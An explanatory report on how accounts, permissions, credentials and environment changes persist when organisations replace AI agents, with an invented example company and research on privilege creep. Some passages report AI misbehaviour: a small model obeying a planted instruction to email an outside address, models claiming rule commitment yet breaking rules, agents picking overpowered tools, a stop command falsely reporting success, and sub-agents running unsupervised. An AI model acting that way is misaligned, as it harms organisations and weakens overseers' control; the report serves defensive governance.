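# Accumulated permissions, credentials and configuration changes inherited by replacement AI agents

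## What replacing an AI agent changes and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, write code and keep computer systems running. To do this, an agent needs access to other systems: an account to log in with, permissions attached to the account, and keys that prove it may use them. An organisation that replaces an agent usually changes the model, sometimes by editing one line of settings, and leaves the access in place.

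Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also hosts agents for customers. *Update Agent*, its reference page for changing a hosted agent, lists the model and the account the agent runs as (`execution_identity`) as separate fields. That account can be a role in the customer's own Amazon cloud. Both fields are marked "Omit to preserve", as are those for instructions, tools and connections to outside servers. A customer who sends only a new model name therefore gets a new model running under the old account, with everything else unchanged.

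Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also treats an agent's model and the role that carries its permissions as independent settings under a single agent ID. Callers of *UpdateAgent* must send the role with every update, even when changing only the model, and the obvious way to fill in that field is to copy the old value.

These interfaces show what organisations can leave in place when they replace an agent, but not how often they do so. Most of what researchers know about the subject is similarly indirect. They have counted leftover permissions and investigated incidents involving old keys, but they have seldom tracked a handover of duties from one agent (the predecessor) to another (the successor).

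### The layers of an agent

A working agent can be divided into five layers. The model makes the decisions, and the surrounding software gives it instructions, memory and tools. The third layer is the agent's account, and the fourth is the credentials that give access to that account and to other services. The fifth is the environment, which includes the servers, networks and access rules that the agent works on and may have changed.

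Researchers draw the boundaries between these layers differently. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the trained model, the agent as configured, and the process running on a particular machine. It treats credentials as something people assign to the agent from outside and can revoke, renew or share. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use a distinction that fits replacement better. They separate competence (what an agent can work out or plan), affordance (what actions its software lets it attempt) and authority (what the systems around it will permit). Replacing the model changes the agent's competence but leaves its authority the same unless someone changes it.

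Changing an agent's model can change the software around it. According to AWS's *Modify an agent*, the change replaces any customised prompt templates with the new model's defaults. If an organisation had written a caution into one of those templates, the new model would run without it, under the same role.

### Accounts, permissions, credentials and infrastructure files

An account is the identity under which an agent logs in to other systems, and administrators attach permissions to it. A permission is a rule that allows an account to perform an operation on a resource, so reading a customer file and changing it require separate permissions. The standard vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which called the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and defined it as the unit of accountability in a computer system.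 The paper also set out the principle of least privilege, which says that an account should hold only the permissions its present work requires.

A credential is a key, token, certificate or password that proves the right to use an account or service. In an office building, the account would be an entry in the staff register, the permissions would be a list of doors, and the credential would be a badge that opens those doors for whoever holds it.

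Replacing an agent's model does not replace its credentials. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers of the service store keys in a vault and the agent works with a placeholder. The service attaches the real key at the edge of the network, and only for destinations the customer has approved. This improves security by keeping the key hidden from the model, but it also means that someone has to replace the key in the vault, separately from any change to the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions and credentials, like memories, as part of an agent's lasting state, and notes that a stored credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Its survey of 435 works found more about how agents accumulate and retrieve state than about how they give it up.

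NIST, the US standards agency, defines "infrastructure as code" as managing and provisioning an organisation's IT infrastructure through machine-readable configuration files instead of by hand. An engineer or an agent edits a text file that specifies how servers, networks and access rules should be set up. After someone accepts, or merges, the edit, a tool applies it to the real systems. The agent itself can be an entry in these files. AWS tells customers who manage agents this way to edit the model property in the code and deploy the result.

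### An invented example

The company in this example is invented, and so are its numbers. It uses an operations agent to keep its servers running. The agent started with 12 permissions. After 14 months its account holds 40:

| Permissions | Number |
|---|---|
| Needed for present duties | 15 |
| Needed once, for work that has ended | 18 |
| Never needed | 7 |
| Total | 40 |

So 25 of the 40 are surplus access, meaning access beyond what present duties require. The 18 that once had a purpose come from privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that nobody removed when the need ended.

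Six credentials are live. The first is the agent's own token, which is short-lived and expires on its own. The second is an API key, a long password that one program uses to access another, issued by the vendor of a monitoring service. The third is an OAuth refresh token, which lets a program keep getting new access to an outside service without asking anyone again. The fourth is a deploy key that opens a code repository. The agent created the last two keys itself, for helper accounts that run smaller jobs.

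Over the same 14 months, the agent merged 30 changes to the infrastructure files, and 3 of them widened access to some system. It widened access a fourth time directly in the cloud console, the web page where administrators change settings by hand, so that change does not appear in the infrastructure files.

### Four kinds of replacement

People use "replacing the agent" for operations that differ a good deal in what they leave behind.

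| Kind of replacement | Model | Surrounding software | Account | Credentials | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | New | Mostly the same | Same | Same | Same |
| New provider | New | Same or new | Same | Same, apart from the key for calling the model | Same |
| New agent on the old account | Usually new | New | Same | Same | Same |
| New agent on a new account | Usually new | New | New, but the old one stays open until someone closes it | New, but old ones work until they expire or someone revokes them | Same |

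The last column is the same in every row because the invented company's four access-widening changes are settings in its systems, not parts of the agent, so they survive every kind of replacement. The successor also has all 40 permissions on its first day if the company switches to a new model version, a new provider or a new agent on the old account.

A new account can be a clean start, but someone has to decide what it may do, and copying the old account's list of 40 permissions is easy. Closing the old account is a separate task, as is finding the monitoring vendor's key and the two helper accounts.

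Even changing an agent's provider can disturb very little. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, built software for moving an agent between models, machines and chat services. In one trial, they switched an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code while it stayed on Slack. The agent kept its stored identity and memory, its software and its 22 old task records through that switch and several other moves. The evidence comes from a single agent and from Zhao and Zhao's own records, but this is one of the few documented cases of an actual changeover.

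An agent's behaviour is harder to carry over to its replacement than its files are. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona, memories and rules and tested them in 5,760 runs of workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each run the model chose a course of action, met pushback, and chose again. Compliance with the rules differed by 3.3 percentage points between one pair of models and 2.5 between another, more than the variation between repeat runs of the same model. The remaining pair differed by 0.7 points, which was within that variation.

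These effects are small. The 2.5-point result is barely statistically significant, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions and held no real permissions. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a new model with the same files will behave as the same agent. In the invented company, a successor that handles pressure differently would still have the same 40 permissions.

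### Human successors and the account that belongs to the post

When a human operations manager leaves, the company normally closes that person's account and opens a new one for the next manager. The new manager has to ask for access, and somebody has to grant it. This process is imperfect, but the old permissions stop and a person decides on the new ones.

An agent's account is often tied to a role, with a name like "operations-agent", and stays the same whichever model does the work. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for an identity that several individuals may use. Operators have sensible reasons to keep the same account when they replace the model. Other systems refer to the account by name, scheduled jobs depend on it, and closing it on the day of the changeover could stop the servers the agent looks after.

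Accountability suffers if the company's logs record only the account, because changes by the predecessor and the successor then look alike, and an investigator needs the date of the swap to tell them apart. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which is about physical agents such as robots that keep learning after deployment, describes a related weakness in registered identifiers, which stay the same after the agent they were registered for has changed. A model swap produces the same mismatch within hours.

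### Why organisations replace agents

Most replacements are routine. Kang and colleagues list upgrades, the retirement of old models and cost as ordinary parts of running an agent. Here the organisation had no complaint about the old agent, and nobody has a particular reason to check what it could access.

Disputes with a provider force quicker changes. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months, after the company refused to lift limits on military use of its models. The health department disabled Claude but told staff it would preserve user history (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*). The Secret Service's chief information officer said of the Claude models in its coding application that "they're easy to change out" (FedScoop, *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s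 Claude*). About 100 Treasury engineers moved to other companies' coding tools, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the migration had gone easily (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The State Department replaced Claude in its internal chatbot with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 (The Decoder, *Federal AI shakeup*).

A federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But in September an appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, made under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

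A model can also disappear with hardly any warning. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after a US export-control order. All of these cases are evidence about the model layer, and the agencies' systems were mostly chatbots and coding assistants. The accounts and keys underneath presumably stayed in place, and a team replacing a model in a hurry probably will not stop to review permissions, but both points are inferences from how such systems work.

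The remaining reason to replace an agent is loss of confidence in how it has behaved, and leftover access matters most in this case. In a firm where AI agents run the daily business, for example, a human board might rely on its power to dismiss them much as it would rely on its power to fire a chief executive. Surplus permissions need only routine cleanup after an ordinary upgrade, but when the board dismisses an agent for bad conduct, it has reason to distrust them, because that agent gathered the permissions, created some of the keys and changed some of the access rules.

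If the invented company's board orders only a new model, the successor gets the 40 permissions. The helper accounts keep running on keys the predecessor made, and the console change stays in force even though it doesn't appear in any file. If the problem came from the agent's memory or instructions rather than its model, the successor inherits the problem too.

The board would learn very little by asking the successor whether it will follow the rules. Kang and colleagues tested three models, and each said in every run that it was strongly committed to the rules. With the same persona and memories loaded, the models then broke the rules in between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs.

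An old agent may still be running after it is replaced. Zhao and Zhao's software shuts out an old copy only if that copy follows the software's records of who is in charge. It cannot stop a detached copy that still holds working credentials. To stop one, they write, somebody has to revoke the credentials, or the outside services have to refuse the copy.

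## Permissions that outlast the work they were granted for

Of the 40 permissions on the invented company's agent account, 18 are privilege creep. A permission counts as creep when an earlier task required it, no current duty does, and the account can still use it.

IT departments often use the term more loosely. TechTarget's online dictionary entry *privilege creep* defines it as a gradual accumulation of access rights beyond what people need to do their jobs. That definition would also cover the company's other 7 surplus permissions, which the agent never needed. The narrower meaning is more useful because the 18 permissions and the 7 got onto the account for different reasons and need different fixes.

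### Creep, over-granting, escalation and growth

An agent may need a permission for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. Partway through, it has to edit a second file, so the software that controls its tools gives it access to that file. Once the tests pass, the agent no longer needs access to the second file. Any access it keeps is what Santos-Grueiro calls lingering authority. The agent also asks to read some packaging notes, which are never relevant to the task. Access to the notes would be surplus too, but it would not be creep, because no task ever required it.

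Over-granting means giving an account too many permissions at the outset, and it may produce more excess permissions than creep does. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared granted and required permissions in 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only when something calls them. Developers had granted a mean of 683 permissions per application, while the applications required a mean of 2.4. Wildcards, single entries that cover a whole family of operations, inflate the mean for granted permissions, and the medians were 9 granted and 1 required. The applications were not agents, and a permission counted as required only if an analysis tool could infer the need for it from how the code behaved. This kind of comparison also cannot separate over-granting from creep, because an earlier version of the code may have used some of the permissions that now look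 unnecessary.

Official guidance also mixes permissions that outlast their purpose with permissions that were too broad from the start. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, uses "scope creep" for permissions that organisations set too broadly at the design stage. One of its examples is a calendar bot that had too much access from its first day because it could see everyone's meetings.

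Privilege escalation means gaining access beyond what anyone intended to allow, traditionally by exploiting a software flaw. Privilege creep, the buildup of old permissions on an account, requires no flaw or misconduct, because a person approved every permission involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies "capability creep" as escalation, but uses the term for a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. An agent can do that with newly granted permissions, whereas privilege creep exists even if the agent never uses the old ones.

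An agent's duties can also grow legitimately. The invented company's agent started with 12 permissions and now needs 15, so at least 3 of those it properly holds were added later. A growing list is therefore weak evidence of creep. If an agent's work has changed, it can hold many permissions it no longer needs even though its list has stayed the same.

It can be hard to tell when an agent no longer needs a permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives a practical objection to limiting access tightly. A token that can only read one code repository is safe, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. By contrast, Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises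 within 18 months* (2026) that an agent should not keep broad access simply because it might need it again someday.

It is reasonable to let an agent keep an unused permission only if someone can name the specific future work that needs it. A report that the agent produces every quarter justifies keeping the permission through the eleven weeks when it goes unused, but the possibility that a database might need another repair does not.

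### How an agent collects permissions

In July 2026 Microsoft described a common way for agents' permissions to grow. A team gives a new agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the work seems to require only read access. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so it grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this growth "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". It gives no figures for how often this happens, and it sells tools for managing such access, but the account is plausible.

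In the invented company, the operations agent might have read access to the billing database so that it can check whether the billing server is healthy. One night a bad update damages some records. An error message shows exactly which access the agent needs to repair them, and the engineer on duty grants it write access. The agent finishes the repair by morning and no longer needs that access, but no message appears when a permission stops being necessary.

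Suppose also that the engineer used a ready-made "database editor" role, which includes the right to delete whole tables, something the repair didn't require. One decision in the middle of the night has then added one permission to the 18 and another to the 7, so an agent can be given excess permissions after its first day too.

The engineer may well have meant the access to be temporary. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. It also describes teams that grant owner or administrator roles to get a pilot project moving and never narrow them once the project works.

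#### Approvals that people save for reuse

Coding agents add a kind of standing permission that human staff don't have. Many ask the user to approve a command before running it, and the user can often save the answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the choice "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this for a shell command normally writes a rule into a settings file at the root of the project's repository, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. A developer who wants to stop being asked about the test suite can approve every later command that begins with the same two words. If the command joins several others together, one approval can save as many as five rules. Approvals for changing files, however, lapse when the session ends.

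Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as the company notes. Anthropic published the figure while explaining why it was making auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, the default on several plans. Even so, a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to consider which approvals should still apply next year. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals saved during ordinary work covered from about a tenth to all of the later actions that would otherwise have needed approval, depending on the product.

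A saved approval differs from a permission on an account because it removes a question that the agent's software would have asked a person, while the outside system still applies its own rules. Like an account permission, it can outlast its purpose and pass to a successor. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. We can infer from this design that a new model in the same installation works under the approvals people gave while the old model was running. A company that switched to a different maker's coding agent would probably leave the rules behind, because they are written for Claude Code.

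#### New tools and borrowed accounts

Each tool a team connects to an agent adds permissions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent match up data across systems and take actions that no one authorised as a whole. A team that approves tools one at a time never reviews the combination. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of permissions, so 12 permissions make 66 possible pairs and 40 make 780. Most pairs are harmless, but a team is unlikely to check all 780. The team also can't count on the agent to leave its stronger tools alone. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

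*AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that an agent can inherit the permissions of the employee who launches it, which may include access the employee gathered over years. Because of this privilege creep, the agent can have access unrelated to its assignment before it starts work.

In the Immuta interview, Scott describes permission creep among agents as a different problem from creep among staff, not a faster version of it. Employees collect access gradually as they change roles or join temporary projects. An agent might work for several employees with different permissions, or create another agent for part of a task, which leads to access decisions that nobody foresaw when the original agent was deployed. Agents and employees do gain access differently, but the failure to remove it afterwards looks much the same.

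#### Nothing prompts anyone to remove them

When an employee changes jobs inside a company, the move could prompt someone to check their access, but often it doesn't. TechTarget notes that employees may need their old privileges during a transition, and that organisations rarely revoke them afterwards. An agent's job can change without even that prompt, because someone can give it different duties under the same account name by typing a new instruction or connecting another tool.

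In a survey of IT and security leaders by the security company Delinea, 42% said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended, Help Net Security reported. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and some rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Delinea, which sells products that control this kind of access, did not ask what happens when an agent is retired or its model is changed. An organisation that does not remove access after a session probably has no better arrangement for a change of model.

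The official advice is to tie access to the work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors tell organisations to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. Microsoft expects most deployments to keep one stable identity for each agent and put time limits on roles, tokens and approvals. Either approach would have ended the billing agent's write access on the morning after the repair. The invented company uses a stable identity without the time limits, which lets permissions pile up.

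### Measuring access that stays open too long

A count of surplus permissions shows how many there are on a given day, but not how long each has been open or whether it ever had a purpose. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, devised a set of measures that separate these things. Their method needs a workflow with a known series of steps, numbered from 1 to T. At each step t it compares four sets of permissions:

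- A(t): the permissions the agent can use just before it acts
- N(t): the permissions that this step needs
- F(t): the permissions that this step or any later step needs
- H(t): the permissions that some earlier step needed

A(t) covers everything the agent can reach, including through live credentials and access that others have delegated to it, so it can be longer than the administrators' list of grants. In the formulas, ∖ means "leaving out", ∩ means "that are also in", the upright bars mean the number of permissions that remain, and Σ means the sum of these counts over all T steps.

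Capability-step exposure = Σ |A(t) ∖ N(t)|

This is the broadest measure. At each step, it adds one for every open permission the step doesn't need, whether the permission was opened too early, stayed open too long or was never needed.

Stale-after-use exposure = Σ |(A(t) ∖ F(t)) ∩ H(t)|

Yu and colleagues' direct measure of privilege creep includes only permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step needs.

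Never-required exposure = Σ |A(t) ∖ F(1)|

F(1) contains every permission the workflow needs from beginning to end, so the workflow never needs any granted permission outside it, and the presence of such permissions indicates over-granting.

Residual privilege debt = |A(T+1)|

The debt is the number of permissions still open after the last step. It can include permissions of both kinds, so a large debt does not by itself prove creep.

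#### A three-step example

Yu and colleagues illustrate the measures with an agent that reads an object, updates a configuration and sends a status message. Each step needs one permission. The agent can receive all the permissions at once for the whole task, receive each one on demand and keep it, or receive each one on demand and lose it when its step ends.

| Step | Needs | Open under a task-wide grant | Open under on-demand grants | Open under step-by-step grants |
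|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Read, configure, message | Read | Read |
| 2 | Configure | Read, configure, message | Read, configure | Configure |
| 3 | Message | Read, configure, message | Read, configure, message | Message |

The task-wide grant leaves two unnecessary permissions open at each of the three steps, for a capability-step exposure of 6. On-demand grants leave none open at step 1, one at step 2 and two at step 3, for a total of 3.

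The stale-after-use measure excludes permissions that are not yet needed. Under either method, no permissions are stale at step 1, the read permission is stale at step 2, and the read and configure permissions are stale at step 3, for a total of 3.

| Measure | Task-wide | On-demand | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-step exposure | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Stale-after-use exposure | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
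| Never-required exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual privilege debt | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the total exposure here, but it doesn't reduce permission creep. The agent still finishes with all three permissions, just as it would if it had received them at the start.

#### Twelve simulated workflows

Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 workflows, four each from file storage, communication and cloud operations. Each workflow had four to seven steps. They added a full-access policy, which opens every permission listed for the field. A program replayed fixed requests, with no AI model involved, and recorded which permissions were open at each step. The figures are averages over the 12 workflows.

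| Policy | Capability-step exposure | Stale after use | Never required | Residual privilege debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Task-wide | 26 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| On-demand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step-by-step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing full access with only the permissions a task needs removes more than three quarters of the total exposure, but none of the exposure from stale permissions. An organisation that tracked only the total would think it had nearly solved the problem. It would still need to expire or remove permissions that have served their purpose, because narrower grants only eliminate those that nobody needs.

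Most of these numbers follow from arithmetic, so they are less informative than they look. Every step in these workflows needs exactly one permission, and no permission is needed twice. With T steps, the stale exposure under on-demand grants must therefore be 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1), or T(T − 1)/2. Workflows of four, five, six and seven steps give 6, 10, 15 and 21, which average 13. Stale exposure grows roughly with the square of the length of the work because each leftover permission counts again at every later step, and an agent that serves for 14 months has many later steps.

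The full-access figure of 117.33 depends on how many unneeded permissions Yu and colleagues put on their lists, so it is not an estimate of anything in a real company. The zero for step-by-step grants also follows from the study's design, because that policy relies on an oracle, an answer key in which they wrote down the one permission each step needs. Nobody has such a key for an operations agent whose work includes retries, detours and recurring jobs, and Yu and colleagues present the policy as an upper bound, not as something a company could install.

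#### One small model and a planted instruction

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues let Qwen2 7B, a small open model, choose its own actions in a simulated mail task: read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. They ran the task 24 times, covering the four policies, three random seeds, and versions with and without a trap. In the 12 runs with the trap, the agent received a delivery receipt after the approved reply, containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. By then the agent no longer needed its permission to send for the task.

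The model tried to send the second message in all 12 runs. Under the three policies that leave permissions open, it succeeded in all 9 runs. Under the step-by-step policy, the software blocked all 3 attempts, and the model went on to archive the original message. The agent completed the required steps in all 24 runs, so expiry did not interfere with the work in this case.

The three seeds produced identical outcomes, so the test is closer to one observation per policy than to a sample. Qwen2 7B is also much weaker than the models companies now use as agents, and its readiness to obey a planted instruction is a poor guide to theirs. The refusal is more general, because the software around the model produced it and would have stopped any model that made the same request through the same tool. The test shows one way a leftover permission can lead to harm, even if it was entirely proper a moment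 earlier, but does not measure how often this happens.

### What a successor on the same account starts with

Yu and colleagues excluded handovers between agents from their study, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Residual privilege debt is the permissions that remain open when the work ends. Permissions stay with the account when the model changes, so a successor that takes over the account starts with the permissions its predecessor left open, unless someone removes them.

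The hypothetical company's agent would leave a debt of 40 permissions and a surplus of 25. The debt counts every permission left when the workflow ends, as if none were still needed, but a successor that takes over the duties still needs 15 of the 40. The debt is therefore the right figure when a company retires an agent without replacing it, and the surplus is the right one when it replaces the agent.

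A permission's category can also change when a successor takes over. Stale-after-use exposure depends on H(t), the record of what earlier steps needed. If an auditor restarts that record with the successor, it begins empty, and permissions that were stale under the predecessor appear never to have been needed.

| Permissions | Number | Counted from the predecessor's first day | Counted from the changeover |
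|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for present duties | 15 | In use | In use |
| Needed once, for work that has ended | 18 | Stale after use | Never required |
| Never needed | 7 | Never required | Never required |

Seen only from the changeover, the company appears to have given its new agent 25 unneeded permissions. That total is correct, but it leaves out where the permissions came from, which is what makes the cleanup manageable. Each of the 18 was granted for a task, perhaps one with a ticket and the name of someone who can confirm that it is finished. The other 7 have no such task, so the company has to ask which role or tool brought them in. If it concludes that its only mistake was granting too much at the start, it will write a stricter starting list for its next agent and let permissions accumulate again.

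Exposure keeps growing even if the successor gains no new permissions. If its duties stay the same, the successor adds 750 permission-days of surplus access in its first 30 days, 540 from the 18 old permissions and 210 from the other 7. If it also collected new surplus permissions at its predecessor's rate, a third agent would take over 14 months later with 65 permissions, 50 of them surplus.

The true figure would probably be lower, because some of the successor's new tasks would happen to need permissions the account already has. If the billing records needed another repair, for example, the successor could start immediately, but no engineer would have decided that it should have write access to the database.

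The list of 40 also understates what the successor can reach. Yu and colleagues' definition includes access through live credentials and delegation, so here it covers access through the two helper accounts, but the list doesn't show what those accounts are allowed to do.

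## Credentials that stay valid after the agent is gone

If the invented company deleted its operations agent's account, all 40 permissions would be deleted too, but five of the agent's six credentials might keep working. The company keeps the list of permissions itself, but a credential works wherever a service accepts it, and another business often runs that service. The monitoring vendor can't tell that the company has stopped using an agent. Its systems answer any request with a key that the vendor issued and has not cancelled.

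Closing an account normally invalidates only the credentials attached to it. The credentials that cause trouble are mostly standing ones, which stay valid between tasks until someone revokes them or they reach a distant expiry date.

### Who issues a credential and what ends it

| Credential | Who issues it | Where copies lie | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The platform that hosts the agent's account | The running program | Its expiry, often within an hour |
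| API key | The outside vendor | Vaults, settings files, scripts | Someone cancels it with the vendor |
| OAuth refresh token | The outside service, after a user consents | The program that makes the connection | The user or the service withdraws it, or it expires under the service's rules |
| Deploy key | Someone makes a key pair and registers it with the repository | Private half on a server, public half on the repository | Someone removes it from the repository |
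| Certificate | A certificate authority, inside or outside the company | The server or program that uses it | Its end date, or earlier revocation |
| Key for a helper account | The system that hosts the helper account | The helper's settings, and perhaps the agent's records | Someone cancels it or closes the helper account |

Changing the model does not revoke the agent's credentials. Even a short expiry time makes little difference, because the surrounding software fetches a new token when the old one expires. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* describes a typical arrangement, in which a GitHub App, a program with its own permissions on the code-hosting site, uses tokens that expire after an hour. To get the next token, the app identifies itself with a private key that the company downloaded when it set up the app. The one-hour limit therefore helps if someone steals a token, but not if they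 have the private key. A replacement agent in the same installation would keep receiving new tokens as long as the app and its key remained in place.

API keys are easy to copy, and deleting one copy leaves the others working until someone cancels the key with the vendor. Administrators might overlook some of these copies. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. They found that deleting an agent's memory file did not erase the notes in it, because the session transcript already held the same text. The notes in the test were harmless, but a key that an agent had written down would presumably survive in the same way.

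A service usually issues an OAuth refresh token after a person clicks "allow". Railway, a software hosting company, says its OAuth connections let outside programs act for a user with permissions the user has granted. The grant belongs to the user's account with the outside service, so deleting the agent's internal company account doesn't revoke it. Some services cancel the token after a period without use, while others keep it valid until somebody revokes it.

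Certificates are the easiest long-lived credentials to reason about because each has an expiry date. The issuing authority can revoke a certificate before then, but this only works if the systems that receive it check for revocations. Once the agent's account is gone, a system that looks up the account will refuse the certificate, but one that checks only the signature and date will accept it until it expires.

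### Deleting the account at the invented company

If the company deletes the operations agent's account, the agent's own token stops working immediately, or within the hour at services that check only its signature and expiry time. The monitoring key still works because only the vendor can cancel it. The refresh token still works if an employee approved the connection, because it depends on that employee's account. The two keys the agent made also still work because each belongs to a helper account that is still open.

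According to GitHub, deploy keys have no expiry date and stay active even if the person who created them loses access to the repository. They are read-only by default, but a key with write access can do whatever an organisation member with administrator access can do.

Other clean-up work sometimes removes a deploy key as a side effect. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* sets out when this happens for keys that a program registered:

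| What the program used to register the deploy key | What the company does later | What happens to the deploy key |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Deletes the token | GitHub deletes it |
| Personal access token | Regenerates the token | It keeps working |
| OAuth app token | Revokes the token | GitHub deletes it |
| GitHub App user token | Revokes the token | It keeps working |
| GitHub App installation token | Uninstalls or deletes the app | It keeps working |

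Regenerating a personal token leaves any deploy key created with it in place, so a company that replaces its tokens every few months might wrongly assume it had dealt with everything made using the old ones. Deleting the token does remove the deploy key, so an employee who deletes an old token may leave the replacement agent unable to deploy code. GitHub recommends apps over deploy keys, but a deploy key that an app registered remains valid after the app is gone.

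GitHub acknowledged in *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024) that deploy keys are hard to track. Since October 2024, new organisations on GitHub have had deploy keys switched off by default, but GitHub left them on for existing organisations to avoid breaking anything. An administrator can see who added each deploy key and when it was last used, but only for one repository at a time.

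The helper keys are harder to find because no employee asked for them. IDSA's *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did*, a commentary from an identity-security industry group, recommends listing every account and token that an agent creates in the same inventory as the company's other identities. Some services limit the problem by requiring a person to open each account, as GitHub does even for accounts used for automated work. GitHub also deletes SSH keys unused for a year, according to the deployment company DeployHQ. That rule would eventually remove a helper account's abandoned key, but not one that a forgotten job still uses every night.

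### Helper agents that keep running

An agent can start other agents, usually called sub-agents, to do part of its work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Australia's industry department paid for, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent in charge, with nobody supervising them or aware that they exist. They recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down all its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit so that any left running eventually stop by themselves. They do not estimate how often this failure happens.

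Li and colleagues had each coding agent try to stop a background task, five times per product. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running every time. Codex CLI stopped the task properly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. These were ordinary processes, not sub-agents, and the results apply to particular versions of products that change quickly. Even so, an operator who relied on Claude Code's message would have believed the work had ended.

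In a separate test, Li and colleagues checked whether a sub-agent could write files outside its assigned folder. In all 45 runs across the three products, it could if and only if its parent could. None of the products gave sub-agents narrower access by default. A sub-agent that outlived its parent in one of these products would therefore probably keep the parent's file access, though the test did not cover that situation.

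Some systems keep agents running on purpose. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes software in which a background program manages all sessions, including those of sub-agents. The sessions continue after the user disconnects, which is useful for long jobs but means that closing the window does not stop the work. Messages for an inactive agent wait in a queue until it becomes active again. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents built on the open-source program OpenClaw, whose scheduled jobs can run in sessions separate from the agent's main one, so someone who ends only the main session may leave the schedule in place.

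Revoking access does not always stop a running agent, because some systems check permissions only when a task begins. Reid and colleagues warn that in long chains of delegation, a revocation has to interrupt agents that are already working.

### How many idle agents still have working keys

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks, and *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results in October. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Of the agents examined, 19% used non-expiring API keys or tokens embedded in their configuration. A replacement agent that took over the configuration would inherit any key stored there.

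Arrakis is a vendor studying its own customers, who may not be typical, and it has an interest in finding forgotten agents. Its definition of inactivity also includes some agents that are working as intended. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 90 days, so it can look dormant at 60 days but not at 180. Quarterly schedules could therefore explain part of the gap between 76% and 44%, but none of the 44% itself, some of which could be annual jobs and agents kept for emergencies.

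About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. An agent started this way has the same access it had when it last did useful work.

The study counted only agents that were still switched on, so it does not cover keys left behind by agents that companies had deleted. Arrakis did not report how many of the idle agents had been replaced by newer ones.

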